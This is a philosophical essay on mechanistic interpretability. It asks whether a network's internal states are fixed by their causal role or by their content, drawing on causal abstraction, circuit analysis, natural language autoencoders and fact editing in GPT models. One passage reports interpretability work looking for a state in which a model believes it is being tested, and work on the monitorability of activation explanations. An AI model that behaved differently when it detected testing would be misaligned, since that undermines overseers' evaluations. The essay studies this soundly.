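Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the idea with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1:

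H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, where a positive output means yes

This is right for all four inputs. The obvious algorithm stores each input in its own variable, V₁ and V₂, and then checks whether both are 1. Suppose we match V₁ with H₁. We run the network on (0, 1), where H₂ is 0.94, and replace H₁ with 0.60, its value on (1, 1). The algorithm now has V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1, so its answer is yes. The network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so its answer is no, and the match fails.

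However, H₁ and H₂ are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. When we replace the first coordinate and rotate forward again, H₁ becomes 0.60 and H₂ becomes 1.28. The output is then 0.08, which means yes. The algorithm passes every test of this kind if we intervene on these coordinates instead of on H₁ and H₂ directly.

Geiger and colleagues devised a method that finds such rotations automatically. The researcher supplies an algorithm, chooses a layer, and sets the number of dimensions for each variable. The method then runs the network on pairs of inputs, transfers part of the rotated state from one run to the other, and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. It adjusts the rotation to make the answers agree more often but keeps the network's weights fixed. The score is the proportion of transfers on which the answers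 agree.

The method was tested on a three-layer network that had learned the equality task from examples. With 16 neurons in each layer, a search through groups of neurons in the first layer scored at most 0.60 for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, where guessing would give about 0.5. After a rotation, the score was 1.00. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step, never did much better than chance. The objects were lists of random numbers that stood for nothing, so content played no part in defining the variables, but the hypothesis came from psychologists' ideas about how people solve the task.

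Researchers can get a perfect score and still be wrong about what a state is. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, when the sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word entails the second matched the model perfectly. But through further interventions, they could split the matching state almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, so the network seems to have stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, by contrast, further interventions showed that the state matching B₁ did not contain the first object's identity.

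### When every network implements every algorithm

Anyone who explains implementation by a mapping has to decide which mappings count. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that on a naive view nearly everything implements nearly every program. Suppose a stone passes through four physical states in four seconds, and a program alternates between two states, A and B. If we call the stone's first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, then on that view the stone has run the program.

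The usual reply is that the stone matches only one sequence of states, and that nothing in it corresponds to what the program would have done in other circumstances. David Chalmers added that a program's states should have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, with the right causal relations among them. Causal abstraction seems to include these requirements, since the algorithm and the model must agree under interventions as well as in the actual run.

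A circuit from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows why this may not be enough. It solves the equality task with two inner variables:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0

D₂ = 1 if the right answer for all four inputs is yes, and otherwise 0

C = D₂

The circuit computes its answer in one step, and nothing uses D₁. But suppose we translate its states by setting B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 if D₁ = D₂ and otherwise 0. The translation is reversible, and B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, both D₁ and D₂ are 0, so B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1. If we change B₁ to 1, keep B₂, and translate back, we get D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, and the answer changes from no to yes, as the original algorithm requires. Every other intervention also matches the algorithm. By this test, the circuit implements an algorithm that it does not appear to use, because the algorithm's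 final step, comparing B₁ with B₂, happens when we translate back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible almost everywhere. If we allow any alignment map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- Its possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
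- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets a sufficiently complicated map recover the input from the network's state and assign whatever values the algorithm would have at that point. The third lets the map translate values altered by an intervention back into some network state that produces the algorithm's answer. The researchers describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

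Their experiments compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, linear maps like the rotation above, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks. In the trained equality network, the researchers located the algorithm mainly in the early layers with linear maps, but nearly perfectly in every layer with non-linear maps. On untrained equality networks, the most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent.

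Sutter and colleagues then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because these models do not meet its last condition. The most likely explanation is that the map, itself a trained network with up to eight layers, learned to do the task. By contrast, the score of linear maps in the largest model followed roughly the same trend as the model's own performance during training.

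Stich relied on his mirroring requirement to rule out arbitrary functions from states to formulas. The theorem indicates that, for networks of this kind, the requirement rules out very little unless we limit the map. So anyone who identifies a network's states by their place in an algorithm has to say which maps are allowed, and Stich's opponents can ask whether they can do that without mentioning content.

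### Many explanations of one small network

Even quite strict limits can leave many possible circuits and interpretations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit inside it and test each one in isolation, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates by dividing a neuron's activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations.

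Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that passed every intervention test. They found 159 ways to do this, with at least one for each algorithm. They fixed a convention for the labels, so none of these numbers comes from swapping 0 and 1, as in the gate that can be read as AND or OR.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

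Networks that had to compute several gates at once, up to about four, allowed fewer interpretations, so language models, which do many things, may be less ambiguous than toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say it would need to be demonstrated. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the algorithms circuits carry out stay fairly constant across training and model size, even when the circuits' components change. If that holds generally, two models are more likely to share an algorithm than a set of components.

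Knowing what the inputs and output of the XOR network stand for would not have reduced the 85 circuits to one, because all of them have the same inputs and output. Only the content of the neurons in between could distinguish them. Stich's opponents might naturally use these results, but they would need a way to determine that content without already knowing which gates the neurons implement.

### Limits on the map

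Most researchers allow only linear maps. Components that read the residual stream take weighted sums of its coordinates, so later parts of the network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. This reason depends only on how the network is built, not on what its states mean. The restriction to linear maps rules out the translation of D₁ and D₂ above, which is not linear. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares circuits in different models, also limits how much its linear maps may magnify a state.

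But requiring maps to be linear can exclude too much or too little. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols stored them in a way that no linear map can separate, although *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of this for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. A more flexible kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural. Anyone who knows English would suspect that result, so content helps us notice the error. But the error is causal, because the map connected things that the network keeps separate.

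Another formal check, which does not limit the map's shape, is to fit the map to a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues tried this with rotations. The score stayed at chance when the random network was small, but it rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through. A high score on a trained network is weak evidence for the mapping if a map of the same kind does as well on a random network of the same size.

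Preferring simpler explanations doesn't require semantic interpretation either, but researchers must decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers debated the same trade-off for probes and never settled it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can determine which explanation to choose, and ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

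Testing a map on new inputs seems to be a stronger check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, it scored low. A map that has memorised which state goes with which answer cannot give the answer for a new state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also treats prediction as central, and cites work in which variables located by linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs, such as questions with prices in a different currency.

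This requirement can make content relevant again, because someone has to decide which new inputs count as instances of the same task. For the equality network, these can be new lists of random numbers, and choosing them involves no content. But suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces, and we try it with arrows that point up or down. We expect the algorithm to carry over because we think of two arrows as having the same or different directions, just as two faces have the same or different expressions. Similarly, a researcher who tests a map on unseen names has to know which strings are names. The inputs on which she wants the match to hold therefore depend on content, although the test at each input compares only outputs. This is dependence in selection, as with the prompts for the GPT-2 circuit.

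Some philosophers would say that a system implements an algorithm only if its states have content. Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and in terms of causal abstraction this could mean allowing only interventions that are meaningful operations on states that represent something. On that view dependence on content is constitutive, since a network whose states represented nothing would implement no algorithm. But on many theories, including the one that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* favours, an inner state gets its content largely from its causal role in the algorithm. Identifying the content would then require already knowing the algorithm, and vice versa. A theory could avoid this circle by determining the content of inner states in some other way, but it would have to do so for the middle neurons, since the inputs and outputs do not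 settle which algorithm the network implements.

The paper accepts that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because each match allows someone, at least in principle, to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But it restricts which of these algorithms explain anything. Any of them will do if the aim is to account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs, but most will fail if the aim is to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. The algorithms that predict better are likely to use states that are native to the way the network works. A defender of Stich can accept this, since whether a prediction comes true does not depend on what anyone takes the states to mean. But we then learn very little from the claim that a network implements an algorithm until we add which kinds of map we allowed and which inputs we tried.

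## What a semantic label adds to a state already picked out

Suppose a researcher has decided which maps to allow and has found the inner variables of the equality algorithm in a network. She has picked out B₂ by its role alone. It has one value when the third and fourth inputs are equal and another when they are not, and the network's answer depends on that value. She then calls it "the sameness detector". The label might only describe a state she had already identified, or it might add something the role leaves out.

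### Deriving the label from the role

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* derives the content of B₂ from its role, assuming that the inputs and the output already have content. If the first two inputs stand for shapes and the last two for facial expressions, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, then B₂ is 1 exactly when the two faces have the same expression. The network's answer is reliably right only because of this match, so the natural content for B₂ is that the two faces have the same expression. In the hand-built network, the neurons h₃ and h₄ jointly inherit this content because they play B₂'s role.

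If the last two inputs stood for arrows, B₂ would mean that the arrows point the same way, and "sameness detector" would still be a good name. But suppose that only the fourth input changes its code, so that 1 now stands for a frown and 0 for a smile:

| x₃, x₄ | h₃ + h₄ | Original code | Fourth input reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | both smile | one smiles, one frowns |
| 1, 0 | 1 | one smiles, one frowns | both smile |
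| 0, 1 | 1 | one smiles, one frowns | both frown |
| 0, 0 | 0 | both frown | one smiles, one frowns |

Every weight and activation is the same as before. The network still solves the task perfectly if we also reverse its output code, so that 0 means no and anything above 0 means yes. But B₂ is now 1 when the faces differ, so it is a difference detector. The wiring fixes only the numerical fact that h₃ and h₄ are both inactive when x₃ equals x₄.

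A state therefore needs a particular content to count as a "detector of matching expressions", but not to count as a "state with B₂'s role". The label still adds something to a list of observed causes and effects, because it implies a prediction about new inputs. If a child could do the task with faces but not with arrows, then on the paper's account the child's version of B₂ would represent sameness only within a limited domain.

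### Harding's three criteria

The derivation took for granted that B₂ represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether part of a model represents a property. She draws them from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
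- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding turns each criterion into an experiment with probes. Activations carry information about a property if a probe trained on them can predict that property on new inputs. To test for use, a researcher changes an activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions. She then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If a model is continuing the phrase "the man with the children", removing the information that the subject is singular should take it from giving "is" nearly all the probability to splitting it evenly between "is" and "are". If the model switches to "was" instead, she has probably disturbed something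 else.

The neurons h₃ and h₄ meet the information criterion, since their sum is 0 exactly when the last pair matches. To test for use, we can hold h₃ at 0.5 and h₄ at 0 on every input, which removes all information about the last pair. The answer then depends only on the first pair and is right for 8 of the 16 possible inputs instead of all 16. In the circuit that computes its answer in one step, the variable D₁ carries perfect information about the first pair, but nothing uses it. Both tests work the same way whether or not the numbers represent anything, such as faces.

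Harding illustrates misrepresentation with BERT, a language model from Google. Suppose BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. She changes an activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. This test needs a true label for "waltzes" and a measure of how good an output is, and Harding stipulates both.

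### Why error needs a standard

Error is hard to define from causes and effects alone, because a state always has exactly the causes and effects that it has. The hand-built network illustrates this if we allow inputs other than 0 and 1. With inputs 1, 0, 0.501 and 0.5, neither pair matches, so the algorithm's answer is yes, but the network outputs about 0.008, which means no. The second pair's difference is so much smaller than the first's that the later neurons respond as if the second pair matched. Raising h₃ from 0.001 to 0.01 changes the network's answer to yes. By Harding's test, then, the network misrepresented the second pair.

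But the last two inputs might instead be measurements of the same length with a little noise. Then the pair does match, so the network was right and raising h₃ introduces a mistake. The activations and their effects are the same in both cases. Even if we know that the output is wrong, we can't tell from that which state caused the error, since lowering h₁ from 1 to 0.1 also changes the answer to yes. We attribute the error to the state for the second pair because we have already decided what each state represents.

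There is also an algorithm on which the network makes no mistakes. It outputs no if the difference within one pair is less than 1/199 of the difference within the other, and yes otherwise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses the general problem that if a network almost fits an algorithm, someone can write a slightly different algorithm that fits perfectly, and the errors disappear. To say that the network made an error, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well. The paper suggests two possible reasons to do so. The larger system may treat certain responses as mistakes and tend to correct them, or the simpler algorithm may lead to better predictions. Neither reason involves content, so although error requires a standard of correctness, that standard need not come from a semantic interpretation.

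Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse in poor light also causes. If the state's content is whatever it varies with, the state means "dog or badly lit horse" and is correct in both cases. A common response is that the content depends on what the state is for, but this can be ambiguous too. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, gives the standard example of toads, which snap at small, dark, moving spots. In a toad's usual surroundings these spots are insects and also food, so evolution could have favoured the mechanism as a detector of spots, insects or food. Whether a toad that snaps at a moving pellet has made an error depends on which of these we choose.

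Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves misrepresentation out. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- It carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman claims only that the conditions are jointly sufficient. Against Harding's third criterion, Yetman argues that a representation's accuracy does not by itself explain success or failure. A traveller who always holds a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who never leaves them. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map helps its owner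 get between any two points in the city.

The objection about tasks seems fair, but the one about error does not apply to Harding, who requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The highway map is an example of misrepresentation that happens to do no harm. Dropping the misrepresentation criterion does not remove the need for content, because someone still has to say which behaviour is related to the feature. The Toronto map carries information about the ink in the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because its owner does nothing related to ink. The equality network's behaviour, however, is related both to matching expressions and to equal numbers, so Yetman's conditions allow either label for B₂.

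### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan criticised Stich in 1989 for missing regularities that content captures, but she agrees with him that content does not determine the type of a computational state, as she argued in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999). For Egan, two mechanisms that compute the same mathematical function by the same algorithm are the same mechanism as far as a computational theory is concerned, whatever environment they are in. Her example is David Marr's theory of vision, which describes states that represent the depth and orientation of surfaces. If a random mutation produced the same visual system in a very different environment, its states might not vary with depth, and we might be unable to say what they represented. But the system would still compute the same function.

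Egan nevertheless thinks content has several uses. It makes a formal theory easier to follow and lets theorists refer to states they cannot yet describe formally. Most importantly, it connects the theory to the question that prompted it. People want to know how we see depth, and specifying a mathematical function does not answer that question until someone interprets some of the states as representing depth. The same states might by chance also vary with the stock market, but that would be irrelevant to the study of vision. On this view, calling B₂ a sameness detector explains how computing a function of four numbers amounts to comparing faces. Egan later called such a description a gloss, which accompanies the theory but is not part of it.

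She concedes in a footnote that naming a mathematical function is itself a semantic description, since it treats the states as standing for numbers. This matters because renaming the inputs and outputs of the network that adds modulo 113 turned addition into multiplication without changing any cause or effect. If the function determines a computational state's type, then so does mathematical content, and only everyday content, such as depth or faces, remains a gloss.

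Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that everyday content helps to determine the function a system computes. A gate whose output is high if at least one input is high might be connected to two pressure sensors and a robot arm. If pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves when there is pressure on either sensor, and we explain this by treating the gate as OR. If pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sensors, and we explain this by treating the same gate as AND. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent makes the difference. Egan could answer that the choice between OR and AND is not part of the theory, but then the mathematical function would be a gloss, as the content is on her view.

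In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she responds that the difference is causal. Once we have specified how the gate and the arm respond to the voltages in each arrangement, we don't need content to determine the computation. This seems right about the arm's movements, but it fits awkwardly with her earlier claim that a computational description does not depend on the environment. If the connections determine whether the gate computes OR or AND, rewiring the sensors changes what the gate computes. She could treat the sensors and the arm as part of the device, although Shagrir thinks the same ambiguity can arise for the whole system.

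Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object by appealing to how neuroscientists work. Experimenters look for signals that vary with something like the onset of a cue, provisionally take a signal to represent it, and then revise the signal, the content and the proposed computation together. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too closely involved in identifying vehicles to be a mere gloss, though they allow that a finished theory might do without it. Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, that a cue or an edge in the visual field is an experimental variable, not a content, and that a content can help someone discover a vehicle without being an essential property of it. Mace and Roskies' evidence does seem to concern discovery, and given their concession about the finished theory, it doesn't show that vehicles depend constitutively on content.

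### Labels scored by prediction

Nobody has a complete algorithm for a language model, so researchers cannot derive labels as we did for B₂. They often use automated interpretability, which scores a description by how well it predicts a unit's activity. Units in random networks have often scored about as high as units in trained ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the method to OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2. It notes, as OpenAI acknowledged, that researchers cannot use the score to tell a description of what a unit does from a description of something that merely goes along with it. In the equality network, "the two faces match" and "the last two inputs are equal" predict B₂ equally well until somebody changes the code.

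In Harding's terms, such a score is evidence about information but not about use. Information and use can differ even in the equality network. The neuron h₃ is active only when the first face smiles and the second frowns, and h₄ only when the first frowns and the second smiles. Descriptions based on inputs would give the two neurons different labels, and each label would perfectly predict when its neuron is active. But the later neurons use only the sum of h₃ and h₄, so a description based on effects would give both the same label, "the faces differ". The neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" is an example from a real model, since the automated description of its inputs did not mention the name.

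Researchers can test a claim about a state's effects by intervening on the state. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", a feature that the researchers had labelled "Texas" became active. When they suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude, but the answer came from Claude itself, so the test could have shown that the label was wrong.

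### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no list of units to label. It uses two modified copies of a language model. The verbalizer takes an activation vector in place of a word's vector and generates a few short fragments of English. The reconstructor takes those fragments and produces a vector â. Training minimizes the squared distance between â and the original activation. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate code is text. In versions for three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

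Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot check an explanation's accuracy directly. Instead, they count an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. This objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. The developers keep it in English by first training the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, and then penalising it for moving far from that style.

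Šekrst and Geld argue that this test shows only that a sentence identifies an activation. They imagine an explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If someone replaced the rest with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

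According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic's researchers deleted individual claims about the input text from explanations of activations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, followed by false claims on a related subject, then unrelated false claims. The trends were noisy, and the test did not cover claims about the model's own processing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to test whether true accounts of activations beat false ones. True accounts beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. They beat fluent accounts with one, two or four falsified claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

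More training does not solve the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims about the input in explanations for the Claude models does not fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations reveal information a model has but leaves out of its output, such as that it has made something up. Performance improved early in training on all their tests but later got worse on some.

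Chen thinks part of the trouble comes from reconstructing a single vector. For simplicity, suppose an activation is one number. Under one explanation, it is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Under another, it is 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the two explanations get the same reward even though they describe different possibilities. Chen's alternative rewards an explanation for capturing the whole range of activations compatible with it. In three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

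### Whether a good label helped to fix the state

In all these tests, the researchers identified the state before anyone described it. For example, a natural language autoencoder starts from the activation at a particular layer and position in the text. If the description scores well, the words carry information about the state, but this doesn't show that the state's identity depends on its semantic content. Semantic content does affect which states researchers study if they keep only the units with high-scoring descriptions.

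Researchers can also use the reconstructor to get from a description to a state. In one of Anthropic's case studies, the explanation of an activation in the middle of a rhyming couplet indicated that Claude was going to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, reconstructed a vector from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The researchers used content to find this direction, but it can be defined by its numbers alone, like the three-neuron cat direction.

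The label may still go beyond what the experiments established. Anthropic used the same method to look for signs that a model believes it is being tested. Making the prompts more realistic changed the measure in the expected direction, which is good evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that responded only to artificial wording or typical benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way.

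## Beliefs and other states named by what they say

Labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" name a topic. Stich's targets were states that people name with a whole sentence, such as Jones's belief that he has won the lottery. Unlike a topic, a sentence can be true or false, and a person can believe it, doubt it or hope for it. So a language model needs more than a state for the bridge before we can say it believes the bridge is in San Francisco. It also needs a state that distinguishes that claim from "The bridge is in Chicago". That state should last while the model processes other text, and affect its answers when the subject comes up. In 1990 Stich and two colleagues argued that some networks have no such states.

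### A network that judges sixteen sentences

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a small network, Network A, that judges whether sentences are true. It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. The first eight inputs encoded an animal and the last eight encoded something it might have, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

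The team trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, which stores each proposition as a separate item, B would have one identifiable item that A lacks. But each of these networks stores everything it has learned in 68 connection weights and five added constants, and each of those numbers is used for many sentences. The two networks differ in many of these numbers, and none of the differences is a state for "Fish have eggs".

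The other premise is Ramsey and colleagues' claim that people ordinarily treat beliefs as functionally discrete states that have content and cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call this propositional modularity. It implies that someone can lose a single belief, as Henry does when he wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also implies that a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. For example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to expose the butler's alibi, and we assume that there is a fact about which one he relied on. Ramsey and colleagues say it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a part in one of Network A's answers.

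Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs. They did not argue that it does work like that, and Stich later rejected the inference that if a theory of belief is false, there are no beliefs. They also argued that the many possible networks that could store the information that dogs have fur have nothing in common that a theory of units and weights could describe, and are "a chaotically disjunctive set" in its terms. If that is right, only content unites the systems that believe that dogs have fur. Stich's opponents could infer that having this content is part of what makes a state belong to the type, while Ramsey and colleagues infer that a science of such networks does not need the type.

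The comparison of A with B is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained on the same 16 sentences from different random weights would usually differ widely too, so the spread of the differences does not show how either network stores a particular sentence.

The argument also counts against Stich's own syntactic theory, because if Network A has no separate states for its sentences, the theory has nothing to assign formulas to. In a footnote to *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich refers readers to the argument and says that his theory will not fit such networks comfortably.

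### Whether a belief needs a part of its own

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but argues that this does not stop the stored propositions from being causes. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though the chemical structure that realises the gene may not appear in any law of biochemistry. Likewise, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology without being a distinct part of the network. Egan also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over many parts.

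Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose a memory consists of two weights, (2, 1), and a question is also a pair of numbers. The answer is found by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The answer to (1, 1) is 3, and the answer to (1, −1) is 1, so both answers use both weights. Adding (2, −2) to the weights makes them (4, −1), which changes the second answer to 5 but leaves the first at 3. We can also write the original weights as 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1). The second part contributes nothing to the first answer, so it is idle when someone asks the first question, although no weight belongs to it alone.

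The example works because the two questions are at right angles, whereas Network A's codes are not. "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" share six of their eight active inputs, and all 16 sentences pass through four hidden units, where at most four patterns can be at right angles to one another. Ramsey and colleagues are therefore probably right about their own network. They conceded that finding a hidden discrete code in such networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely. A large language model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for such a code.

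Other critics looked for beliefs in a network's activity. "Dogs have fur" produces the activations (21, 75, 73, 12) in Network A's hidden units, a point in four-dimensional space. Cluster analysis, which groups such points by distance, had already found sensible groups in NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. Its patterns for vowels were separate from those for consonants, and versions trained from different starting weights had similar clusters. This is a good reply to the claim that such networks have nothing in common, since a theorist can state the similarity without interpreting the patterns.

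Activation patterns are less convincing as an account of belief, because they last only while the network has the relevant input. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but Ramsey and colleagues reply that in Network A these dispositions are inseparable, so it makes no sense to call one active and another idle.

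Andy Clark suggested that we can identify the beliefs behind an action by asking whether the person would have acted without them. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objected that this test fails when the person has another belief that would have led to the same action. If Clouseau reached a conclusion from a belief about the train, he might still have reached it without that belief by remembering that the hotel was closed. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part. Researchers found the same problem in GPT-2 small, where other attention heads took over when they removed the ones that copy the name. But they could also see which heads copied the name in the unaltered run, and nobody can do this with Clouseau.

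"Discrete" also has weaker readings. In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks common sense makes claims about inner structure. If common sense requires only that some mechanism implements our beliefs, no discovery about networks could refute it. If it requires the mechanism itself to consist of belief-like symbols, a discovery could refute it, but there is little evidence that ordinary people think this.

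According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark similarly holds that having a concept is having a set of skills that need not share a mechanism and may look unrelated to someone with no interest in everyday psychology. Content would then be part of what defines the type, because nothing else would unite its members. Stich replied that philosophers should do empirical work instead of issuing proclamations about what ordinary people think.

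### Changing one fact in a language model

In the 1988 commentary *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich considered a network that answers yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" and then learns to answer no. He expected the weights to change throughout the network, with no identifiable cluster of elements standing for the proposition before and after. Language models later let researchers test something close to this.

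Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They gave the model a prompt, disrupted its processing of the subject's name with random noise, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the MLPs in the middle layers.

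The team then changed individual facts by altering one weight matrix in one of these MLPs. Let k be the activation vector that the matrix W receives when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", and let v be an output that would make the model continue with "Rome". In simplified form, the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The same operation changed the second answer in the two-weight memory. The new matrix gives v for k, and its output for any vector at right angles to k is unchanged. The real method adjusts k to limit the effect on other subjects, whose vectors overlap with it. After such an edit, the model gives Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower across a range of wordings, and most of its other answers stay the same. So a change to one answer need not be spread throughout the network, although Stich had expected that it would be.

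A successful edit to the matrix does not show that the model had stored the fact there, because the edit may override a fact stored elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that researchers could change a fact by editing layers where tracing found no sign of it, and that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit.

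An edited fact also tends to lack the connections that a belief normally has. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether each of about 5,000 edits also changed the model's answers about related facts. If an edit gives someone a new son, for example, the model should also change its answer about the boy's siblings. The editing methods often failed to produce such changes. In one way these edits are more discrete than common sense requires, because even ordinary beliefs do not strictly come and go one at a time. As Egan points out, a man who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something.

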